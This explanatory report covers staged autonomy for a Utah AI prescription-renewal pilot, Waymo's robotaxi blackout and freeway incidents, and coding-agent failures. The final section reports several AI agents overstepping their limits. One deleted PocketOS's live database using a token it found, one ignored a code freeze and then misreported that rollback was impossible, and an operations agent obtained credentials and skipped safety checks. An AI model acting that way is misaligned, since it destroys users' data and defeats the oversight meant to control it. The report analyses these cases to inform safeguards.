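Before the launch, several Utah clinicians reviewed the drug list and had some of the riskier drugs removed. They did not catch everything. After members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and adding new conditions for others:

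- For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the agent would ask about bleeding, other medicines and planned procedures before every refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. Patients would also need current laboratory results on file and a physician visit at about day 90.
- For the diuretic chlorthalidone, patients would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit at day 90.
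- For steroids such as prednisone, the agent could never renew a short course on its own, and long-term users would see a physician at day 60 and then every quarter.

These limits are better than a single rule for all 192 drugs because they concentrate physicians' time on the drugs most likely to cause harm. They also weaken one of the Office's reasons, in the same memorandum, for not requiring access to a patient's full medical record. The Office said the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposed laboratory checks for four drugs on the list.

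The Office's stronger argument is that some patients would lose access. By one estimate, 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so many may have no record that Doctronic could retrieve. The Office therefore recommended that the agent ask patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and note the reason if they refuse. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without a prescriber's approval. However, the Office acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them face to face, and that past records help most with long-term illness.

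### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months (summarised by Fierce Healthcare). The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of them supported the renewal in 97% of cases. The agent escalated the other 28% of requests (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*), and physicians considered 31% of those escalations too cautious.

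Applied to 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is generous because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, and might also have questioned some of the 655 approvals. All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and they judged each case on the information its agent had collected, so they could easily miss a question the agent should have asked. The sample was also small. The state has started an independent review.

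The 22 cases were not necessarily dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its agent and the physicians above "minor-to-moderate risk".

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. This would save physicians' time, but a looser threshold usually also approves some cases that should be escalated. If the system approved all 87 of the overly cautious escalations and 10% of the 193 appropriate ones, the number of renewals without a physician's support would rise from 22 to about 41 in every 1,000 requests.

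### Objections from physicians and security testers

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot, which they had learned of only after it was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that without that decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

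The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), replying that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. These points are a good answer about the first phase, but they don't show that the later phases will be safe. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

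The American College of Physicians argued that, in the later phases, agreement between the agent and physicians does not by itself establish that the agent can safely work alone. It also pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. An agent might correctly renew the drug but miss the patient's decline, and the agreement rate would not fall.

Security researchers also found possible weaknesses in tests where someone deliberately tries to manipulate the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely, and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The hard stops are a strong answer for those drugs, but the point about typical users is weaker because it doesn't cover attackers. As Andon Labs' vending machines showed, people may keep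 trying until something works, and a trick that one person finds can spread quickly. Before each new phase, the state could have testers attack the complete system, including the identity and pharmacy checks, and measure whether a wrong prescription reaches a pharmacist.

### What moves a pilot forward or back

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how well the AI's decisions match physicians' and how many cases patients and pharmacists escalate, but it sets no passing score for any measure. The state's reply to the board requires "consistent safety" before the second phase begins, without defining it. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, possibly because it had not reached 250 patients or because the state wanted more evidence.

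The agreement has no rule for moving back a phase either. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The Office can also amend the safety protocol, and either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Officials would have to decide how to use these broad powers after something had gone wrong, perhaps under pressure from the company or the public. A rule written in advance would be easier to apply.

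### How much a clean record proves

Such a rule could use a simple calculation. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in a fraction p of cases, and the cases are independent. The chance of no serious error in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, a clean record of n cases would occur less than 5% of the time. The bounds below assume that physicians find no serious errors:

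| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Point in the pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | End of Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | End of Doctronic's first phase |
| 500 | 0.6% | End of Nolla's second stage |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | End of Doctronic's second phase |

If Nolla's agent makes no serious errors before physicians stop approving its prescriptions in advance, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 12 over the next 400 patients. For Doctronic, the corresponding rate is 1.2%, which would also mean 12 serious errors over the next 1,000 patients. The true numbers may well be zero, but the first stage can't rule out 12, and in the second stage a physician would find each error only after the agent had issued the prescription.

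A poor choice of acne cream is usually less dangerous than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, so a shorter first stage is easier to defend for Nolla than for Doctronic. However, Nolla's agent also has to judge what condition the patient has, while Doctronic's starts from a clinician's earlier decision.

With one serious error in n cases, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.95% after 500 cases. The company would need about 790 cases with only that one error to bring the bound back to 0.6%. A state could therefore let an agent advance after 500 cases with no serious errors, or after 790 with one error whose cause the company has found and fixed.

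In the final stage, sampling gives much slower warnings. Suppose Doctronic's agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and its serious error rate rises to 1%. A 5% sample contains 50 renewals and has about a 40% chance of including any of the month's ten errors. A 10% sample has a 65% chance. Sampling blood thinners more heavily than vitamins would catch more of the dangerous errors with the same number of reviews.

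### When the bound is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, that later patients resemble earlier ones, and that reviewers find every serious error. Each assumption can be wrong in a prescribing pilot.

Several renewals for one patient are not independent, because the same undisclosed illness could make all of them unsafe. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many users return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If 500 renewals come from 200 patients, the cautious bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. Both pilots count patients instead of prescriptions, which avoids treating one patient's renewals as independent.

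Early patients may also be healthier than later ones. Suppose the agent makes serious errors for 0.1% of patients with simple needs and 2% of those with complicated needs. If 5% of early patients have complicated needs, the average serious error rate is about 0.2%, and there is a 38% chance that 500 cases will contain no serious errors. If that share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to about 0.9%, above the 0.6% bound. The company can reduce this risk by comparing the age, illnesses and medicines of new patients with those of the patients physicians reviewed, and bringing back physician approval when the mix changes.

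Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only half of the serious ones, 500 cases with no serious errors found provide about as much evidence as 250 perfectly reviewed ones, and the bound doubles to 1.2%. Slipping in cases with known errors, as the café chain could do with its buyer, would show what share the reviewers catch.

Some harm takes months to appear. A diuretic can gradually upset a patient's blood salts, and long-term prednisone can weaken bones. Suppose a pilot enrols 100 patients a month for five months and follows each for 90 days to detect harm. At the end of the fifth month, only the 200 patients from the first two months have completed follow-up. The bound for this kind of harm is therefore 1.5%, even though physicians have reviewed 500 decisions.

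The calculation does not cover deliberate attacks, because a thousand cases with honest patients provide almost no evidence about how the agent responds to someone trying to deceive it.

### Cases of a type nobody has reviewed

A clean record also can't show how the agent handles situations that haven't come up yet. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new type. Physicians sort the reviewed cases into types, count the types that have appeared exactly once, and divide that number by the total number of cases. If 15 types have appeared exactly once in 500 cases, the estimate is 15/500, or 3%.

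This works because if we compare each of the 500 cases with the other 499, exactly 15 are of a type that doesn't appear among the others. A case from this group would therefore have been new about 3% of the time. The next case should be new about as often, provided it comes from the same mix of patients.

The estimate depends on how physicians define a type. If they sort cases only by drug, perhaps four types would appear once, which gives 0.8%. If they also include every other medicine each patient takes, 200 might appear once, which gives 40%. The useful definition includes the features that could change the right decision, such as the drug, the condition, pregnancy and kidney disease. The estimate will leave out any feature that nobody records, because physicians can't sort cases by it.

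For Doctronic, this is a practical problem. If each of the first 250 patients renewed one drug, physicians would see an average of 1.3 renewals for each drug on the list. Since a few drugs are far more common than the rest, many would have no reviews at all. Suppose blood thinners and other anti-clotting drugs make up 2% of renewals. Physicians would then review only five, and even if all five were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for those drugs would be 45%. (The exact formula is needed here, because 3/n is inaccurate for very small numbers.)

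Reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class, as Dinsmore describes, would be much safer. The list has nine classes, so physicians would review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. An alternative that requires fewer reviews is to let common types of renewal move to the next stage while software sends every rare type to a physician. If 3% of cases are rare, this adds about three reviews per 100 patients.

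### After a model update

Under its agreement, Doctronic is expected to improve its system during the pilot, partly by learning from clinical outcomes, but the phases don't have to restart after a model update. In principle, Doctronic could collect 1,250 clean cases with one model and then switch to another without returning to stricter physician review. Nolla's safety protocol can change only with written approval from all parties, but a new model could behave differently even if the protocol stays the same.

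Restarting from the beginning after every update would be too strict. A company that treats 100 patients a month and updates its model monthly would never complete a first stage of 250. It would then have a reason to put off updates, including those that fix dangerous mistakes.

A better rule would require a new test, as European trading rules do after a material change. The company could run the new model on the cases physicians had already reviewed and ask physicians to examine every decision that changed. Recorded answers can't show how patients would answer differently worded questions, so physicians should also approve the new model's prescriptions for its first 100 or so patients, and for longer with high-risk drugs.

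## Driverless taxis: when a blackout overloaded human support

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 829 cars working in the affected area. The cars crossed junctions with dead traffic lights on their own thousands of times, but they sometimes stopped to request confirmation from remote staff. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stalled cars blocked streets, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

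### From the fire to the suspension

A Waymo car normally treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that going ahead is safe. The worker advises the car but doesn't steer it. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog.

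At a city hearing in March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo product director said the cars had coped well early in the blackout. As it continued into the evening, more cars requested checks, answers took longer and some cars stayed where they were.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to a state regulator, gives the city's record of the day:

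| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline to have that car moved |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters leave for another fire, and the city tells driverless car companies to avoid the area |
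| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call the hotline about a Waymo car blocking a street near that fire |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |

City dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

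The hotline had already failed once, on the afternoon of 8 June 2025. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes, but Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. A company that treated this as a failed test would have had six months to fix the hotline before the blackout.

### How many cars stalled

The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 instances. The 1,500 must be a count of stops rather than cars, because Waymo told the regulator that its 829 cars made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or nearly two each. After 96% of those stops, the car eventually drove on. The other 4% is about 64 stops, which fits the authority's count of retrievals.

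A long stop doesn't prove that a car needed help. Waymo points out that only an expert's review of each stop could establish that. The company knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand during the worst of the outage, while SFMTA found at least four such incidents in city records covering a longer period. Both counts may be low because emergency crews had more urgent work than reporting these incidents.

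In January 2026, Waymo refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled or when, calling the information a trade secret (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It later released the figures above. At the March hearing, it still would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car in operation, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

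The length of the stops matters most for judging the harm. The 1,593 stops add up to about 80 hours if each lasted three minutes, and 531 hours if each lasted 20. The staffing ratio is partly public. Waymo (2026) reported in February that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or about one for every 43 cars. The city can't work out how large an emergency these agents could handle without knowing how many requests each one can answer in a minute.

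### How a queue outgrows its staff

This kind of system can fail quickly. In an invented example, a company runs 4,000 driverless taxis in one city. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every 200 minutes, so about 20 requests arrive each minute. The staff can answer 50 a minute. If the cars' requests were independent, more than 50 would arrive in fewer than one minute in a million.

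During a citywide blackout, each car asks once every 50 minutes, and 80 requests arrive each minute. The queue grows by the difference:

cars waiting after t minutes = (80 − 50) × t

After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting. A new request then takes 600 ÷ 50, or 12 minutes, to reach a person. (The real queue would grow slightly more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again.)

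Stalled cars can also create more requests by getting in one another's way. If every 50 waiting cars cause one extra request a minute, the queue reaches about 730 after 20 minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Smith pointed out that pictures from San Francisco showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

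Answering the most urgent requests first can help a great deal. If 30 of the 600 waiting cars are blocking ambulances, fire engines or main roads, staff can reach all 30 in 36 seconds by answering them first. In a first-come, first-served queue, the last of those 30 might wait 12 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that it has since created a triage system.

The same figures can set a limit on the size of the fleet. Staff who answer 50 requests a minute can support at most 2,500 cars if each asks once every 50 minutes. Even 2,500 is too many, because requests arrive at random and the staff can't save up idle time for a busy minute. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the staff as one very fast worker, the average wait in minutes is:

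a ÷ (s × (s − a))

Here a is the number of requests arriving each minute and s is the number the staff can answer each minute. With 40 arriving and a capacity of 50, the average wait is about five seconds. With 49 arriving, it is 59 seconds. During a blackout, 2,000 cars produce 40 requests a minute, so a limit of 2,000 cars would be sensible. The company could run all 4,000 cars on ordinary days if it could quickly take half of them off the road when a blackout began.

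### Why asking for help stopped being safe

Stopping for ten seconds to ask a person is a cautious choice for one uncertain car. Waymo adopted these confirmation checks during its early deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages. In the invented example, a fleet of 100 cars would send only two requests a minute in a blackout, which the staff could easily handle. A fleet 40 times larger would overwhelm them under the same rule. The fleet therefore also needs a rule for how many cars may wait for help at once and what the others do instead.

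Waiting in a traffic lane is also a poor fallback. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition of a safe stopped state needs a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably not fully driverless. A better fallback would put a time limit on each request. After 30 seconds without an answer, the car could pull over or reroute around the junction, if it is safe.

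Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once, and he thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He was right about the main weakness, but the software also contributed because it decided when the cars asked for help, and Waymo's remedy included changing it.

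Waymo told the hearing that it did not suspend service immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations safely. The electricity company's estimates of when power would return also proved too optimistic. A limit based on the queue would not have depended on those estimates. In the invented example, after 100 seconds, 50 cars are waiting and the wait has reached one minute. If the company suspends service then, and requests fall to 30 a minute as cars park, the staff clear the queue in two and a half minutes. If it suspends service after 20 minutes instead, clearing the queue takes half an hour.

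Suspending service doesn't solve the problem immediately, since cars may have to cross more junctions with dead traffic lights on the way to a depot. The peak in reports after 5:55 p.m. is consistent with this, although some people may have been reporting cars that had stalled earlier. Cars should therefore park nearby where possible and return in small groups. Waymo brought its cars back in waves, but many streets were congested by then.

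### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main technical fix gives its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out. The company also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo manager admitted at the hearing that the company had not performed well, and said it now keeps a line of communication open during large events.

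Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue. If the invented fleet asked half as often in a blackout, 40 requests would arrive each minute and the staff could keep up. But the change would also remove a human check from some cases in which the car was unsure. If staff had been telling cars to hold back in 1% of checks, dropping 1,000 checks would send ten cars into junctions that a person would have kept them out of. Before changing the rule, Waymo could measure this risk by having each car record what it would have done without help and comparing that with the remote worker's answer.

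Remote staff can also give a car bad advice, especially when they are rushing. In a Senate inquiry, seven driverless vehicle companies all told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. A federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim. A company that speeds up its staff's answers should check that they remain correct.

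### A load test for the people

Operators should test human support at the request volume they would expect in a specific emergency, such as a citywide power cut at rush hour with every car on the road. European trading firms must test their systems at twice their recent peak in message volume. A similar rule would not be enough here, because twice the invented fleet's ordinary demand is 40 requests a minute, which the staff can handle, while the blackout brings 80.

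| Condition | How to test it | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Many cars ask at once | Send recorded requests from hundreds of parked cars | Longest wait, and share of correct answers |
| Mobile coverage fails | Disconnect a third of the cars partway through | Cars left in traffic lanes |
| Emergency services call | Have city dispatchers ring the hotline throughout | Time until a person answers |
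| Cars need retrieval | Scatter disabled cars around a test site | Time until the last one is clear |

The test should have many cars request help at the same time, because spreading the same hourly total evenly would hide the problem. Waymo's 1,593 long stops average about 2.4 a minute over 11 hours. That average may understate the load on the 70 support staff, because it doesn't show how many stops occurred in the worst half hour, and the same people were also supporting other cities.

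Loss of mobile coverage needs a separate test because it can hide stalled cars from staff. A disconnected car can't request help, so the queue of requests might shrink while more cars stall. Axios reported that the San Francisco outage knocked out mobile networks, and some experts suspected that cars had lost contact with remote staff. In its explanation, Waymo blamed the backlog of requests and didn't mention coverage. In either case, a car needs a safe way to respond when it gets no answer from staff.

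A blackout that leaves the cars needing help also makes emergency lines busier. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's 911 operators received about 40% more calls than average, and the fire department received 58% more. While dispatchers waited for Waymo, they could not handle other emergencies. The test should therefore include the hotline and the remote assistance desk at the same time, especially if the same supervisors manage both.

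Retrieving stopped cars may be the slowest step. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped car remotely, so adding ordinary remote workers would not have removed that bottleneck. Street crews are limited too. At 45 minutes per car, eight crews would need six hours to clear 64 cars.

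San Francisco asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, tabletop exercises and, where a city wants them, exercises on the road. Koopman suggested mock disaster drills with city officials at Waymo's test sites. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that he and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, also want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. This is a good proposal because a rule that is safe for a small fleet can become dangerous as the fleet grows, even if the software stays the same.

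California has since adopted rules that could be used as pass marks for such a test. Emergency officials can send an electronic request for a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also set standards for remote staff. A company is unlikely to meet the two-minute limit if a person has to read and relay each request. In December, a dispatcher was still on hold about the car blocking the street 21 minutes after the city first sent a message to avoid the second fire.

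### Expansion by city, road and weather

Waymo has expanded its operating limits in steps. It launched its taxi service in Phoenix in 2020, according to Police1, and won approval for a commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023.

Before November 2025, Waymo could operate in Northern California only on the San Francisco Peninsula and in San Jose, and in Southern California mainly within the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. On 21 November, a month before the blackout, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a much larger area, including San Diego and Sacramento. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), also had to approve Waymo's updated passenger safety plan, which the company submitted in *Advice Letter 0004*. The CPUC approved the request on 14 August 2026 (CPUC,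 2026).

That wait gave the state a chance to ask for evidence about emergencies. San Francisco's agencies have found that companies cooperate best with local officials while a permit decision is pending. A regulator could require a successful load test at the new fleet size before allowing each expansion.

Waymo introduced freeway driving more gradually. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes more than a year of trips with employees, journalists and other guests. Waymo also tested on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and created more scenarios by varying the behaviour of the car, other road users and the surroundings. It opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, they were available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

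Waymo changed its weather limits faster. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. The limit applied to 3,791 vehicles and did not depend on each car judging the water correctly. It also covered roads other than the one that flooded, which was sensible because the next flood was unlikely to be in the same place.

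Some failures are harder to prevent by restricting where the cars drive. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another recall, in which cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. School buses use ordinary streets, so Waymo had to change the driving software.

### The reversal on freeways

The year of guest rides did not prevent a series of mistakes at closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the events up to June, and later news reports cover the rest:

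| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving while it looks for the causes |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on its driverless cars |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
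| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 10 November | A car tries to pass police who are holding back freeway traffic |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

Waymo found that in some of the spring incidents the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it wrongly gave priority to avoiding another hazard. The update addressed both problems, made cars slow down when they detected possible roadworks, and gave remote staff more ways to help. Waymo then returned to freeways in stages. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 30 July that Bay Area freeway trips were due back within days, about five weeks after freeway driving had begun to resume elsewhere.

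By November, California's DMV considered the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" because construction workers were present. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three cars had entered one closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The DMV's order remains in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. After the DMV issued the order, Waymo stopped freeway trips in every market. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second time that year that safety problems had halted the company's freeway trips in California.

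Waymo also issued two recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Each appears to apply to its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed lanes, and the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that don't stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. It had no fix as of 30 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

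The hand-signal fault also matters for the next blackout, because police officers had to direct traffic by hand at many of San Francisco's dark junctions. A car that crosses those junctions more decisively needs to obey the officers. Waymo should test decisive crossing and response to hand signals together before relying on the outage update.

A clear target would help the DMV decide when to lift the bar. It should be counted in closures, since millions of miles on open freeway provide little evidence about how the cars handle cones. If the fleet met 300 closures without entering one, the 3/n rule from the prescribing pilots would give an upper bound of 1% on the entry rate. A fleet that met 100 closures a day could then still enter one every day. Waymo would need 9,000 closures without an entry to lower the bound to one entry every 30 days at the same 100 closures a day.

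Several cars passing the same closure should count as one case, because they run the same software and may make the same mistake. The Burlingame incident shows the danger and suggests a simple limit. When one car enters a closure, the company's system could immediately bar every other car from that stretch of road. This would not protect workers from the first car, but it might stop the second and third.

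### A good crash record and a bad place to drive

Waymo's overall crash record is strong. The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, reported by Fortune in November 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. At the March hearing, Waymo claimed an 88% reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse in San Francisco. These figures support letting the cars drive in general, but the average crash rate can be low even if the cars do much worse than people in a few conditions.

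Suppose human drivers have the same crash rate everywhere, and driverless cars have 82% fewer crashes except near freeway closures, where they have 20 times as many. If closures make up 0.1% of the miles, the cars' overall rate is:

0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.20

Overall, the cars would still have 80% fewer crashes than human drivers. A regulator looking only at that figure would have no reason to suspect a problem with the closures. To find the limit, Waymo would have to report results separately by road type, weather and situation, including rare situations.

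Crash figures also leave out harm and danger that don't involve a crash. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the October and November closed-lane incidents, so they would not worsen its injury record, even though cars had driven into places where people were working. The 40-minute ambulance delay would not appear in that record either. The 270 million miles also can't be counted as 270 million independent tests of an emergency. The cars crossed thousands of dark signals in San Francisco, but all of those crossings happened during one blackout, which was a single test of the company's support staff.

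Barring driverless cars from freeways could also lead to more injuries. If human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and the 82% reduction also holds on freeways, moving five million miles from driverless cars to human drivers would cause about four more injury crashes. Waymo could avoid some of these crashes by reopening only freeways with no planned roadworks. But its June changes already included measures to keep cars out of planned construction zones, and cars entered closed lanes again in October. Until Waymo can show that its cars stay out of closures, barring them from the whole freeway is the safer limit.

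## Software operations: enforced permissions and gradual autonomy

Waymo's staff had minutes to respond to stalled cars, but an agent that controls software can do serious damage in seconds. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent had been instructed not to take destructive actions, but it found an access key that let it delete the database. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data about three days later.

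### How the agent deleted the database

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

1. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing.
2. The agent ran into a mismatched credential and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, a kind of virtual disk.
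3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software send commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the live data, which was gone in nine seconds.
5. The backups attached to the volume disappeared too.

Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours.

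Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The delete command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

### Which limits Railway's software enforced

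| Intended limit | Form it took on 24 April | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive actions unless the user asks | Instructions to the agent | The agent did not follow them |
| Use the token only for domains | PocketOS's intention | The token also allowed deletions |
| Keep staging work away from live data | The agent's assumption | The token covered the whole account |
| 48 hours to undo a deletion | Enforced in Railway's dashboard | The API deleted volumes immediately |

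When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached a decision. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", but those manage versions of code, so the rule doesn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume. A broader rule would have been clearer, but it would still have depended on the agent following it.

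A token that could only manage domains would have stopped the deletion. Crane complains that Railway's tokens could not be restricted like this. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the token-creation page did not make this option obvious. These limits restrict where a token's commands work, and Abdelwahab describes detailed permissions only for third-party apps. If PocketOS needed a token to manage its live system's domains, even one restricted to that system might have been able to delete the system's database.

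Railway's chief executive first responded that the deletion should not have been possible, adding, "We have evals for this." But the company had documented the danger in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). An employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, that API deletions were permanent and the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. After PocketOS's loss, Railway extended the window to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups. The delay would not have prevented the agent's command, but PocketOS could have reversed the deletion.

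In a similar deletion in July 2025, the limit again existed only as an instruction. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit, and told it to make no changes during a "code freeze". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters and deleted a database with 1,206 executives' records. Lemkin had not realised that the test and live versions of the app shared one database. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself, according to Fortune (2025). Replit responded by separating test and live databases automatically, which would have protected the data, and by adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. That mode helps only while it is switched on, so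 SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but its agent found a token that gave it access outside that environment.

### Microsoft's operations agent

Microsoft has published an account of a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in live cloud services and helps to fix them. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering.) It is a vendor's description of its own product, but it is unusually open about four failures:

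- When the agent's access token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, expired, it rebuilt the login process from its own source code. It got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for reuse.
- Asked to read a screenshot, it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's password or key in some code, copied it into a report, and saved it to memory with a note never to use it.
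- It had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent remembered a similar case that had been safe and shut the machine down anyway.

None of these failures involved an attacker. In the first, as in the PocketOS case, a credential stopped working and the agent obtained another one. A failed credential should therefore trigger escalation, and the agent should not be able to replace it on its own.

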